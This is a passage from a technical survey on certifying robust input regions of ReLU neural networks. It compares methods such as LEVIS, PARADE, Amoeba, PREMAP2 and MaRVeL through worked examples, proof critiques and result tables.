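The upper bound comes from a separate grid search for the smallest change that fools the network. Across fourteen combinations of network and image property, with 50 images each, VeeP's proved range covered on average 96% of the distance to the counterexample this search found, and a run took about 29 minutes. For brightness, it covered 100% on four of the five networks tested, so the two bounds are equal there, up to rounding. The lowest figure was 78%, for hue on a small version of the AlexNet image classifier,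 where simply halving failed stretches reached 25%. These percentages can only understate how close VeeP came to the true limit, because the grid may have missed a nearer failure.

VeeP can also vary brightness and contrast together, but it extends their ranges one after the other. The region is then a two-dimensional box, so the order can affect which maximal box VeeP finds, and a single counterexample no longer determines the box's size.

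### A faster search for the nearest failure

Chehade, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LEVIS*, return to balls in the full input space and to direct minimisation. For a centre c, they look for the input x that minimises the distance ‖x − c‖ among all inputs with a margin of zero or less. To speed this up, they replace the yes/no variable of each ReLU with a pair of continuous ones. If z is the ReLU's input and y its output, they require

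z = p − q, y = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p·q = 0.

The last condition, called a complementarity constraint, forces at least one of p and q to be zero. If q is zero, the output equals the input (the active phase), and if p is zero, the output is zero (the inactive phase). The encoding is exact, and a general nonlinear solver can use its gradients. Chehade and colleagues loosen the condition to p·q ≤ 0.00001 because solvers perform poorly on the strict version.

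A nonlinear solver can stop at a local minimum, so the hybrid method adds a second stage. This stage uses the solver's answer to label each ReLU as active if p is positive, inactive if q is positive, and undecided if both are zero. A reduced integer program then fixes the active and inactive ReLUs in those phases and uses yes/no variables only for the undecided ones, which are usually few.

On handwritten digits, this cut the average time from 10.48 seconds, for the full integer program with bounds from CROWN, to 1.34 seconds. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it cut the time from 17.47 to 5.96 seconds. Chehade and colleagues describe the network as having 894 neurons, but for the digits that figure includes 784 input pixels and 10 outputs. Only 100 are ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier had already handled over 100,000 ReLUs, but only to check balls of a given radius, not to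 find the nearest failure.

The second stage can repair an error only among the undecided ReLUs. A network with one input shows what can go wrong. Let x range from −1 to 1, let the given input be 0, and let the margin be

f(x) = x + 0.3 − ReLU(2x − 0.2).

The network fails from 0.5 upward and from −0.3 downward, so r* is 0.3. Suppose the nonlinear solver moves right and stops at x = 0.5. This is a local minimum, because a small step left leaves the failing inputs and a step right increases the distance. The ReLU's input there is 0.8, so the second stage marks the ReLU as active and has no undecided ReLUs left. With the ReLU held active, x cannot go below 0.1, so the reduced program returns 0.5 as the shortest distance. The "certified" ball runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and contains the failures between −0.5 and −0.3.

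Chehade and colleagues write that the answer is globally optimal if the fixed phases remain consistent with those of the ReLUs. But a user doesn't know whether the phases match those at the true nearest failure, and the method doesn't check.

### Which way the error goes

The distance to a counterexample is an upper bound on r*, and using it as the radius is correct only if no nearer counterexample exists. If the search missed a nearer one, the ball contains it and the certificate is false. Binary search, GeoCert and VeeP instead extend a proved region, so if they stop too soon, the region is smaller than it could have been, but everything in it is still robust.

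Searches sometimes miss nearer counterexamples. Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert's exact results with those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-based search for small perturbations. The true nearest failures were on average 31.6% closer than the ones the attack found, so using the attack's distance as a certified radius would have overestimated the true radius by roughly 46%.

The LEVIS shortcut comes much closer. Chehade and colleagues report an optimality gap of 0.004 on the digits and 0.0009 on CIFAR-10, and call it negligible. The gap is small as a measure of optimisation quality, but every failing input is at least r* away from the centre, so apart from rounding, any error in the distance is an overestimate. If the gap is a difference in pixel values, 0.004 is 4% of the distance of 0.1 that they report for an image of a 7. For a certificate, overestimating the radius by 0.004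 is worse than underestimating it by 0.04, because the ball then contains a counterexample.

The distance found by the fast search can serve as an upper bound on r*, and a complete verifier can then try to prove that a slightly smaller ball contains no adversarial examples. If it succeeds, the upper and lower bounds are nearly equal, and the fast search has avoided most of the queries a binary search would need. Without the verifier's proof, the user has only a good guess about r*.

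For a small power-grid network, Chehade and colleagues solved the full integer program, so the radius there doesn't depend on guessed phases. The network takes the electricity demand at three points and predicts the output of three generators, which must stay within their limits. Around demands of 125, 90 and 100 megawatts, the exact radius was 16.24, so all three demands can change by up to that amount at once. A bound based on Lipschitz constants gave 4.52. That bound is safe, but it multiplies the worst possible growth of every layer, as if one input change could cause them all together. The large improvement therefore reflects the weakness of the comparison as much as the strength of LEVIS. Bounds from a relaxation such as CROWN would have been a harder test.

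Verifier errors can also make the ball too small or too large. When Troxell and colleagues set the radius to 0.999 of the exact value, several verifiers wrongly reported that the network was not robust. In a binary search, this error leads to a ball that is slightly too small. When the radius was larger than the exact value, a bug in one popular verifier produced false proofs of robustness, which would have led to a false certificate. The developers have since fixed the bug.

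### What changes when the centre can move

Chehade and colleagues moved the centre to look for a ball larger than the largest one around a single input. Their first search method, LEVIS-α, finds the nearest failure to the current centre, then the nearest failures along several perpendicular lines through that centre. The average of these points becomes the new centre, and the process repeats until the radius almost stops changing. On the power-grid network, the final balls had radii three to nine times those from the two comparison methods, one of which computed the exact ball around a fixed centre.

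The first version of *LEVIS* (2024) said in its abstract that this method finds "the largest possible verifiable ball" in the central region, but the published version claims only a "large" one. Its theorem states that, for any bounded robust region, the balls converge to one that touches the boundary at two or more points, including two that are almost symmetric about the centre.

The proof in the appendix also requires the region to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Even the two-input network breaks this condition, because it classifies (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) correctly but not (0.5, 0.5), which is halfway between them. Chehade and colleagues acknowledge after the proof that without convexity the search may alternate between two parts of a region and never converge, but they conjecture that this is rare.

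The proof for the convex case also has a gap. It measures the asymmetry of the ball's position by comparing the distances from the centre to the boundary on opposite sides. According to the proof, each move reduces this asymmetry by at least λ times the radius, where λ is the greatest rate at which the region's width changes. But a greatest rate can only limit how much the asymmetry changes and can't guarantee a minimum reduction, so the claimed convergence does not follow.

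Even if the theorem held as stated, its conclusion would not imply that the ball is the largest. Suppose the robust region is a square room, 10 units on each side, with one corner at (0, 0). If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, the measure Chehade and colleagues prefer, balls are squares. The ball of radius 1 around (1, 1) touches the left wall at (0, 2) and the bottom wall at (2, 0), and these points are symmetric about its centre, but the room has space for a ball of radius 5. LEVIS-α may well move on from that corner, but the two points of contact give no reason to think it has found the largest ball.

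Suppose there is also a second, smaller room, 2 units on each side, connected to the first by a narrow corridor. If the given input is in the small room, the largest ball that fits there has radius 1 and touches opposite walls. Nothing about that ball shows that a larger room exists. A ball in the corridor would also touch two opposite walls and would be even smaller. This is the same sort of search gap as the one between maximal boxes, and it appears as soon as the centre is free to move. Chehade and colleagues report a similar problem in practice, where the search tends to get caught in small convex parts of the region.

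The algorithm as printed also has a smaller problem. Each round measures the radius at the current centre and then moves the centre without updating the radius, so the final ball has the new centre but the previous centre's radius. If the measured radius was r and the last move had length m, only a ball of radius r − m around the new centre is certain to be robust. Solving the distance problem once more at the final centre would fix this.

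Moving the centre can also leave the given input outside the certified region. In the earlier example of the large room, with straight-line distance and a given input at (1, 1), the largest disc has radius 5 and is centred at (5, 5). The input is about 5.66 from that centre, so it lies outside the disc. This may not matter for the power grid, because the limits on the generators apply at any level of demand. It matters a great deal for an image, because the correct label belongs to the original picture, and a large ball elsewhere doesn't show that the network is robust around that picture.

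### A collection of balls

The second search method, LEVIS-β, keeps every ball it finds. After adding a ball, it looks for the first failure along some direction from the ball's centre. It places a new centre just inside the ball's surface and, if another ball already covers that point, moves it toward the failure until no ball covers it. Every point on the line before the first failure is classified correctly, so the new centre is always a valid starting point. On the power-grid network, one collection had 52 balls with radii from 0.10 to 23.58. The median radius was only 0.42 because most of the balls were small and close to the boundary.

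Chehade and colleagues say that LEVIS-β "systematically captures the entirety of the verifiable space", but they do not prove it. They only remark that each new centre lies outside the existing balls, so the total volume keeps growing. The total could grow forever without approaching the volume of the whole verifiable space. For example, if each ball added half as much new volume as the one before, the total would never reach twice the volume of the first ball.

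Covering the region is infeasible for images. Most of the balls that LEVIS-β found on handwritten digits had radii below 0.07. With 784 pixels ranging from 0 to 1, a ball of that radius takes up at most 0.14⁷⁸⁴ of the space of images, or about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹. Even if the robust region filled only a billionth of that space, covering it would take about 10⁶⁶⁰ such balls. Chehade and colleagues plot the centres in two dimensions and find clusters that match their search directions, but this can't show what share of the region the balls cover. On these networks the balls also depend on the reduced integer program, so if a ball's radius is overestimated, the collection includes the counterexamples inside that ball.

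To measure how much of the robust region it covers, a method needs an outer bound on that region as well as an inner one. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes both bounds for the set of inputs that satisfy a given condition on the output. If the inner set has a volume of 60 and the outer set a volume of 80, the inner set must cover at least 75% of the true region. LEVIS-β produces only the inner set.

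## How do gradients through a relaxation enlarge or repair a region?

A box around a 784-pixel image has at least 784 widths, far too many to try in combination. The gradient of a relaxation's bound with respect to each face's position can guide the search. A positive bound also proves that the box is robust, so the search needs no complete verifier.

Two early methods work in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues grow a box around a correctly classified input. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, start with a box fitted around many adversarial examples and shrink it until they can prove that the network misclassifies every input inside.

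### Growing a box under a penalty

In Liu and colleagues' boxes, feature j runs from x_j − r_j to x_j + r_j, and the aim is to maximise the sum of log r_j while the correct class leads every rival by at least a small constant. The exact range of the scores over a box is intractable for a large network, so Liu and colleagues impose a stronger condition. For every rival class k, the quantity

v_k = (lower bound on s_y) − (upper bound on s_k) − (small constant)

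must be zero or more.

The program bounds each layer with two relaxations, interval propagation and linear bounds, and keeps the tighter result. The two lines around each ReLU are parallel because the program has to differentiate their slope and so needs an explicit formula for it. Neither relaxation is always tighter. On the box [0, 0.1] × [0, 1] in the two-input network, the parallel lines gave a useless bound of −0.118, while intervals give the exact minimum of 0.1. Liu and colleagues find that intervals do better in shallow or very narrow networks and linear bounds do better in others.

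Bounding the two scores separately also loses some precision, because it ignores dependencies between them that a direct bound on their difference could preserve.

The search uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns the conditions into penalties. Each class k has a multiplier λ_k and a slack t_k = max(0, v_k + λ_k/ρ), where ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

1. Choose starting radii and set every λ_k to 0.
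2. Use gradient descent on the radii to reduce −Σ log r_j + Σ [λ_k(v_k − t_k) + (ρ/2)(v_k − t_k)²].
3. Add ρ(v_k − t_k) to each λ_k and return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. While any v_k is negative, multiply every radius by 0.99 and recompute the bounds.

In the first round, if v_k is positive, the slack for class k equals v_k and the penalty is zero, so only the logarithms move the faces, pushing them outward. If v_k is negative, the slack is zero and the penalty is ρv_k²/2. Its gradient pulls the faces inward, most strongly those that lower the bound most. Step 3 then makes λ_k negative, so the same shortfall is penalized more in the next round. Without multipliers, the penalty would need an ever larger ρ to enforce the condition, which makes gradient descent unstable.

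### The proof comes from the final loop

Steps 1 to 3 can easily end with a box that violates the condition, but the certificate depends only on step 4, which stops when the bounds prove the current box robust. Those bounds are valid for any box, so a badly tuned search may produce a small certificate but not a false one. Liu and colleagues suggest running the search with fast approximate bounds and using strict ones only at the end.

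The loop eventually ends if the correct class leads by more than the small constant at the given input. Li and colleagues note that relaxations tighten as the region shrinks. In the limit, the box contains only that input, and the bounds equal its actual scores. Sixty-nine rounds are enough to halve every radius.

Suppose the search on the two-input network ends with the box [0, 1] × [0, 0.43]. This box is robust, since b stays below 0.5, but the better of the two bounds is about −0.009. One round of shrinking raises it to −0.002, and a second raises it to 0.004, which certifies a up to about 0.980 and b up to about 0.421. With that limit on b, the bound would also have been positive for a up to 1. Shrinking all the radii together reduced the range of a unnecessarily, so the final box need not be inclusion-maximal even among the boxes that the relaxation can prove robust.

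### The relaxation gap and the search gap

The size a method loses has two separate causes. Let S be the size of the largest robust box, R the size of the largest box that the relaxation can prove, and F the size of the box that the search returns. Then

S − F = (S − R) + (R − F).

The first difference is the relaxation gap and the second is the search gap.

The largest robust box in the two-input network has a limiting area of 0.5, with a up to 1 and b up to 0.5. The relaxation can prove this shape only for b up to about 0.424, so R is about 0.424 and the relaxation gap is about 0.076. The other maximal box, with a up to 0.2 and any b, has an area of 0.2. The interval bound is exact there, so the relaxation can prove every box short of that limit. A search that ends at this box leaves a search gap of about 0.224.

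The box that the search reaches depends on where it starts. For example, an idealised search might follow the gradient of log A + log B and slide along the constraint after reaching it. From a box with A = B = 0.05, both faces move out at the same speed and the search ends at the larger box. From A = 0.05 and B = 0.5, the face of a moves ten times faster than the face of b at first, because the slope of log A is 1/A. But b has already passed 0.5 by the time a reaches 0.2, and the search ends at the smaller box.

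The problem is non-convex, because the box halfway between two provable boxes may not be provable. Here, the halfway box extends to 0.6 in a and about 0.71 in b, and it contains counterexamples. A tighter relaxation can raise R, and Liu and colleagues expect tighter bounds to yield larger regions, but F may not grow because the search may still end at a suboptimal box. Restarting from several places can narrow the search gap but doesn't change which boxes the relaxation can prove. The method returns only F, so a user can't tell how large either gap is.

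### How much separate radii gain

Liu and colleagues compared boxes with one shared radius to boxes with separate radii, using the same bounds for both. The table gives average radii on test images, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. For separate radii, it gives the geometric mean. The adversarially trained networks learned from images that an attack program had altered by up to 0.1 per pixel.

| Images and hidden layers | Training | One radius | Separate radii | Ratio |
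|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), 3 × 300 | normal | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| Digits (MNIST), 3 × 300 | adversarial | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), 3 × 1,024 | normal | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), 3 × 1,024 | adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| House numbers (SVHN), 3 × 1,024 | normal | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| House numbers (SVHN), 3 × 1,024 | adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

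Letting the radii differ was almost guaranteed to produce some gain, because the box with equal radii is still a candidate. The much larger gain after adversarial training needs an explanation.

For a linear margin, the gain from using separate radii depends on how unequally the features affect the margin. Suppose the margin at the input is m and a change of r_j in feature j can lower it by c_j·r_j, with every c_j positive. The largest equal radius is then m divided by the sum of the c_j. With separate radii, the region's volume is largest when r_j = m/(d·c_j), where d is the number of features, so each feature uses the same share of the margin. The ratio of the geometric mean of these radii to the equal radius is the arithmetic mean of the c_j divided by their geometric mean. This ratio is 1 if all the c_j are equal, and about 5 if half of them are 1 and the other half are 0.01.

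Adversarial training appears to make the weights more uneven in this way. On one digit image, Liu and colleagues found that some pixels had radii of up to 0.4 for the adversarially trained network, four times the change used in training. They infer that the network has learned to ignore irrelevant pixels, and that the decision boundary runs almost parallel to those pixels' axes, so their intervals can grow without shrinking the others much. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the normally trained network for house numbers gained more than the adversarially trained one for digits.

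### Separate radii on each side

The boxes above are centred on the input. Li, Ji and colleagues (2021) remove this restriction in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*. Their program, Amoeba, gives each feature a left radius and a right radius, adds the two, and maximises the sum of the logarithms of these totals across features. It bounds the scores using only intervals, then applies the same kind of penalty search and final shrinking as above.

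On a normally trained Fashion-MNIST network, the average width of Amoeba's region was 1.33 times that of the centred box with separate radii and 1.41 times that of the box with a single radius. Amoeba took 1.53 seconds per image, compared with 1.43 and 1.23 for the other two, respectively. Li, Ji and colleagues describe their solution as "sound but incomplete", so it has the same two gaps as the centred version, and it has twice as many variables to search.

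A good starting box might help with the search gap. Liu and colleagues found that the radii for different images had almost the same proportions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 on an adversarially trained digit network, and suggested using those proportions as a guide for new images. But Li, Ji and colleagues point out that cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest radii, while the pixels that matter most to the network have the smallest. They instead used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one pattern has to be rearranged to match another. On an adversarially trained convolutional network, the boxes for different digit images were 0.057 apart on average, more than the 0.045 they measured between different classes of digits. The shapes did repeat in fully connected networks. In one adversarially trained on clothing images, the pixels with narrow intervals formed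 the outline of a coat even when the image was a boot. Reusing a shape therefore looks more promising for fully connected networks than for convolutional ones.

### Shrinking a box of adversarial examples

PARADE, Dimitrov and colleagues' program, certifies that a network assigns one particular wrong class to every input in the program's final box. The mathematics is the same as before, with the wrong class's lead in place of the correct class's. Such a box proves that a failure is not an isolated point, but it proves nothing about inputs outside the box, including the original image.

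For changes to pixel brightness, PARADE works as follows:

1. Attack programs supply thousands of inputs near the original image that the network assigns to the same wrong class.
2. PARADE fits a box around them. This box may also contain correctly classified inputs.
3. The verifier DeepPoly computes a linear function L that lies below the wrong class's lead throughout the box. If L's lowest value, e, is zero or more, PARADE returns the box.
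4. Otherwise PARADE finds the sub-box with the largest summed width on which L is at least c·e, where c is a setting between 0 and 1. It then goes back to step 3.

Dimitrov and colleagues hold L fixed while they choose the sub-box, rather than differentiating through the relaxation as Liu and colleagues do. Step 4 is therefore a linear program, and L's weights, its slopes with respect to the input, show which faces to pull in. Differentiating through the relaxation would require a new verification at every step, and small movements of the box can change the bound so much that the steps would have to be tiny. Holding L fixed also lets PARADE use verifiers that aren't differentiable.

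The linear program has only one constraint besides the limits of the old box, so its solution is simple. It pulls in a face of the box along the feature with the largest weight, to zero width if necessary, and then does the same for the next largest. This explains why Dimitrov and colleagues found a few pixels fixed at a single value while most kept a wide range.

The setting c controls how cautiously the box shrinks. In the two-input network, the failures fill the rectangle [0.2, 1] × [0.5, 1]. Suppose the attacks find all of it, so the fitted box has a summed width of 1.3 and needs no shrinking. DeepPoly can't prove this, because it gives

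L(a, b) ≈ 0.385a + 0.615b − 0.692,

which falls to −0.308 at the lower corner. With c = 0, the next sub-box must be provable at once. Since b has the larger weight, its lower face moves all the way to 1, which leaves a summed width of 0.8 and no area. With c = 0.5, that face stops at 0.75 and DeepPoly computes a new, tighter L. As c approaches 1, the search ends near [0.27, 1] × [0.87, 1], with a summed width of about 0.87. The best box that DeepPoly could prove is [0.4, 1] × [0.7, 1], with a summed width of 0.9. The relaxation gap is therefore 0.4 and the search gap about 0.03. The search gap remains because each step makes the best choice for the current L without considering how L will change.

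In tests on a digit network, raising c from 0.45 to 0.85 increased the number of certified regions from 25 to 44, but it also increased the average time from 264 to 871 seconds.

Like the earlier method, PARADE is sound because it returns a box only after the verifier has proved it, and otherwise reports failure. Dimitrov and colleagues also prove that the shortfall −e shrinks by at least a factor of c at each step if the verifier's bound never gets worse on a smaller box. DeepPoly sometimes violates this condition, though Dimitrov and colleagues write that it usually holds. On two digit-recognition networks, the first bounds were so loose that the search did not converge, and they had to shrink the fitted box evenly before starting the search.

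### What PARADE certified

Dimitrov and colleagues compared PARADE with a simpler method, which moves every face of the region inward by the same amount, on five networks for digits and small colour photographs. They counted a region as a success if it contained more than 1,000 adversarial images. PARADE succeeded for 193 of 194 combinations of image and wrong class, and the simpler method succeeded for 141. On the largest network, with about 62,000 neurons, PARADE's median region contained 10⁵⁷³ images and took about two minutes to find.

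Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so 10⁵⁷³ images correspond to an average of only about 1.5 possible settings per value.

For rotations, scaling, brightness and similar changes, the box covers three or four parameters instead of pixels. PARADE then maximises the logarithm of the volume by gradient steps, from 50 or 500 starting points, because any one start may lead to a poor local optimum. It certified 356 of 392 regions, compared with 33 for a method that divided the fitted box more finely but never shrank it.

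Another experiment shows why the proof matters. Dimitrov and colleagues adapted an existing method that accepts a region if at least 90% of sampled inputs are adversarial. It found 24 regions, in which an average of 95.5% of sampled inputs were adversarial. They then sampled a small corner of each region, the one closest to the original image. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half of the sampled inputs were adversarial, and in nine of those, none were.

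Dimitrov and colleagues also adapted Liu and colleagues' method to this task and gave both programs the same starting boxes. In about 200 seconds per region, PARADE certified all 84 regions, with a median volume of 10¹⁸⁴, and the adapted method certified 76, with a median of 10⁴⁶. Spread over 784 pixels, the difference between the medians is a factor of about 1.5 per pixel. PARADE's larger volumes are more convincing because it maximises summed width, not volume. But Liu and colleagues' code uses its own bounds, so we can't tell from this test whether PARADE gained more from a tighter relaxation or a better search.

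### Later versions of the idea

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, the closest recent successor, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) apply the growing method to a network's weights. They look for a large box of weight settings that all keep the network's accuracy on an earlier task above a given level, so later training can change the weights freely inside the box. They bound the loss with intervals, adjust the box's faces by gradient steps with a multiplier, and certify the result afterwards. They acknowledge that the relaxed problem may have a strictly smaller solution than the original and that the search finds only local optima.

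Experiments by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also show that the largest box may not be the most useful. In one run the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes from early in the search left the most room for learning the next task. The later growth was apparently in weights with little influence on the output, while the weights that mattered for the next task had almost no freedom. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and certify each one.

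*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) replaces the box with a union of polytopes (flat-sided regions). Its program, PREMAP2, extends the PREMAP method of Zhang and colleagues. PREMAP2 fixes an outer box and keeps the part where a linear lower bound on the margin is zero or more. Gradient steps adjust the slopes of the relaxation's lines so that this part covers as many sampled inputs as possible. The program then splits a ReLU into its two phases and repeats the procedure on each piece. In the two-input network, one split recovers the entire correctly classified area of 0.6, while no single box can exceed 0.5.

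PREMAP2 also estimates how much of the correctly classified region its proved region covers. It samples inputs and compares the number inside the proved region with the number the network classifies correctly. By default, it stops once coverage reaches about 90%. The region is proved, but the coverage is a statistical estimate. With 2,000 samples, its 90% confidence interval was less than one percentage point wide in most tests. The image experiments varied only small patches, from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, with a limit of ten minutes each.

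Other recent methods find certified regions without gradients. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) uses Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. A solver first proves that no input in a given set receives another class. Interpolation then extracts from that proof a condition that every input in the set satisfies and no input of another class satisfies. The region this condition defines is therefore already certified, and it may be larger than the original set.

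Like PARADE, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds regions that receive a different class. It uses logical reasoning on ReLU networks and tree ensembles, and it found a region for all 3,755 predictions tested, in an average of 0.31 seconds for the neural networks. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) builds a collection of certified rectangles for a target class and tracks the areas it has not yet resolved. If the nearest certified rectangle is no farther from an input than the nearest unresolved area, no closer input of the target class exists. This proves that the distance is optimal, but not that any of the rectangles is as large as possible.

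## How can an exact verifier guide a gradient search?

The gradient methods in the previous section can only return boxes that a relaxation proves. MaRVeL, the program by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, checks its boxes with integer programs instead, which can remove this relaxation gap. An integer program has no useful slope, but when it computes the lowest margin in a box, it also finds an input where that margin occurs, called a weakest point. The network has a slope at that point, which standard software computes with one forward and one backward pass. MaRVeL uses this slope to choose the next box.

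A complete verifier only has to return an input when the box is not robust. MaRVeL needs the weakest point whether or not the box is robust, because in a robust box it shows where the margin is smallest. That point isn't necessarily the input nearest to a failure. A margin of 0.05 that falls at a rate of 0.1 reaches zero after a distance of 0.5, while a larger margin of 0.1 that falls at a rate of 10 reaches zero after a distance of 0.01.

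*VeNuS* (2022), an earlier system for the same problem, guided its search in two other ways. One version treated the verifier as a black box, and the other extended a verifier to compute the gradient of its own results. Black-box guidance works with any verifier but can take a lot of computation. For a 784-pixel image, estimating every slope by moving each face in turn and verifying again would take 1,568 extra verifications per step.

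### The objective and one round of the search

The real problem is to maximise the size of the box while keeping its lowest margin positive. Since gradient steps don't handle that condition well, MaRVeL moves it into the objective and maximises

(size of the box) + λ · (lowest margin in the box),

where the size is the sum of the widths and λ is a positive weight. The box must still contain the given input. A box that maximises this sum need not be robust, because enough extra width can outweigh a negative margin. That is acceptable here, since the verifier checks every candidate and MaRVeL returns only a box that has passed.

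The search starts from a box that contains only the given input. Each round works as follows:

1. DeepPoly computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each rival. If the bound is positive, that rival can't win anywhere in the box, and MaRVeL drops it.
2. For each remaining rival, an integer program finds the smallest lead in the box and the weakest points where it occurs.
3. If all these leads are positive, MaRVeL records the box as the last robust one. It also freezes any face that has reached the edge of the input domain.
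4. Otherwise, MaRVeL goes back to the last robust box and freezes one or more of its faces there.
5. If the candidate failed, or was barely larger than the previous robust box, MaRVeL lowers λ₀, a balance factor that controls λ.
6. MaRVeL moves the faces a small step along the gradient of the objective. It then puts back any face that has crossed the given input and any frozen face that has moved.

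Before step 6, MaRVeL stops if the network misclassifies the given input, if every face is frozen, or if λ₀ has fallen below a threshold. It then returns the last robust box, except in the first case, where there is none to return.

The filter in step 1 can save most of the computation. A digit classifier has nine rival classes for every image, and each one that DeepPoly rules out leaves one fewer integer program to solve. In a very small box, DeepPoly may rule out all nine, which proves the box robust. MaRVeL still solves the program for the rival with the lowest bound, because it needs a weakest point to get the slope it follows.

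The integer programs use Tjeng and colleagues' encoding, with two shortcuts. In each layer, at most 200 ReLUs, those with the widest gap between their lower and upper bounds, get a yes/no variable, and the rest keep DeepPoly's two lines. Each program has a time limit of 100 seconds. The check is exact if no layer has more than 200 ReLUs and the solver finishes in time. Otherwise it may be approximate, and the "weakest point" it finds may not be the input with the lowest real margin.

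### Combining the slopes

If the search followed only the weakest point, it could move the box away from one rival and toward another over which the lead is nearly as small. MaRVeL therefore averages the slopes at the weakest points for all the rivals that DeepPoly did not rule out. It weights each point in proportion to exp(−lead), so points with smaller leads count more.

If two points have leads of 0.1 and 2, their weights are 87% and 13%. But leads of 0.01 and 0.1 get weights of 52% and 48%, although the first lead is a tenth of the second. The weights also depend on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the classifications nor the robust boxes, but those two leads become 1 and 10, and the first point gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

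The weight of the margin term in the objective is

λ = λ₀ · (length of the size gradient) / (length of the margin gradient).

The margin term is thus always λ₀ times as long as the size term, whether the lowest margin is large or almost zero. λ₀ starts at 0.99, which makes the two terms about equally strong, and can only fall after that. As a result, oddly, a failed candidate makes the next step push outward harder, but the newly frozen faces are meant to prevent the same failure. The outward push also gives every free face a chance to move, since a strong margin term could otherwise hold a face in place forever.

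This happens in the two-input network, whose margin is max(0.2 − a, 0.5 − b) and whose given input is (0, 0). Both lower faces are at the edge of the domain, so MaRVeL freezes them in the first round. At (0, 0) the margin depends only on b and has slope −1. The size gradient is +1 for the two upper faces and −1 for the two lower ones, so its length is 2. MaRVeL assigns the slope of −1 to both faces of b, so the margin gradient has length √2 and λ is 0.99 · 2/√2, or about 1.4. The upper face of a moves outward at a rate of 1. The upper face of b would move inward, at a rate of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so it stays at the input.

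As long as a grows enough per step to keep λ₀ unchanged, only a grows, until it reaches 1. The box then stops growing, and λ₀ falls in every round. Once λ₀ drops below about 0.71, the face of b begins to move out, and it stops just short of 0.5. The search found this box, the larger of the two maximal ones, because the slope at the starting point happened to hold back the face of b.

The third stopping rule can interfere with this process. If there are d features and the margin depends on only one of them, the margin term can hold a face of that feature in place until λ₀ drops below 1/√d, which is about 0.036 for a 784-pixel image. If the threshold is higher, the search can end before it pushes the face outward.

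### A run from step 1 to step 90

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen trace one run on a small network with two inputs, both between −1 and 1, and ten classes. The given input is (0.075, 0.93), and its class is 7.

| Step | Box | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only the given input | DeepPoly leaves one rival, class 8 |
| 25 | [0.075, 0.32] × [0.75, 1] | robust; the top face reaches the edge of the domain and freezes |
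| 55 | [0.075, 0.61] × [0.65, 1] | robust; the weakest point is near the lower left corner, close to class 8 |
| 86 | not listed | weakest points near both lower corners, for classes 8 and 6 |
| 89 | fails | counterexample at (0.88, 0.649); the right face freezes at 0.878 and the bottom at 0.649 |
| 90 | fails | counterexample at (0.055, 0.649); the left face freezes at 0.065 |

At step 90 all four faces are frozen, so MaRVeL returns the last robust box, [0.065, 0.878] × [0.649, 1]. Its widths sum to 1.164.

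The box grows very unevenly. Up to step 55, the right face moves about 0.01 per step, while the left face stays at the given input. The slope at the weakest point explains part of this. The margin there rises to the right and upward, so MaRVeL pushes the right face outward faster, even though the weakest point is on the left side of the box and moving the right face can't change the margin there.

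The counterexample at step 89 lies beyond both the right face and the bottom face of the last robust box. Freezing either face would have excluded it, but MaRVeL froze both. This did not make the final box smaller in this run, since the plotted decision boundaries show that neither face could have moved farther.

### The gradient of the lowest margin

The search requires the rate at which the box's lowest margin changes as each face moves. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen instead use the network's gradient at the weakest point, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as the input moves. They reason that the lowest margin equals the margin at the weakest point, so the two gradients must also be equal, and they assign each feature's slope to both of its faces. The chain rule relates the two gradients.

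Write every input in the box as

x = l + (u − l)v,

where l and u list the lower and upper faces and v contains a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. (The multiplication is feature by feature.) A value of 0 puts the input on the lower face, and a value of 1 puts it on the upper face. The lowest margin is then

m(l, u) = min over v in [0, 1]ᵈ of f(l + (u − l)v).

In this form the faces appear only inside f, and the set of possible v does not change with the box, so we can apply Danskin's theorem, a standard result about the slope of a maximum or minimum. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) state it for a maximum in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. If exactly one v gives the best value and the function is smooth, the optimum has the same slope as the function with that v held fixed.

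With v fixed, moving the upper face of feature j by a small amount t moves the input by v_j·t. Moving the lower face by t moves it by (1 − v_j)·t. At a unique weakest point, the correct derivatives are therefore

∂m/∂u_j = v_j · ∂f/∂x_j

∂m/∂l_j = (1 − v_j) · ∂f/∂x_j.

Usually only one of the two can be nonzero. If the weakest point lies strictly between the faces of feature j and the margin is smooth there, its slope in that feature must be zero, because otherwise a small move in one direction would lower the margin. If the weakest point lies on the upper face, v_j is 1, so the whole slope goes to the upper face and none to the lower. If it lies on the lower face, the reverse holds.

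Suppose two features have free faces, and the weakest point lies on the upper face of feature 1. The margin falls at a rate of 1 as feature 1 increases and doesn't depend on feature 2. With λ₀ at 0.99, the two rules give the following movements, before MaRVeL scales the whole step to a fixed length. A positive number means the face's position increases.

| | Same slope for both faces | Correct derivatives |
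|---|---|---|
| Upper face of feature 1 | −0.40 | −0.98 |
| Lower face of feature 1 | −2.40 | −1.00 |
| Upper face of feature 2 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Lower face of feature 2 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
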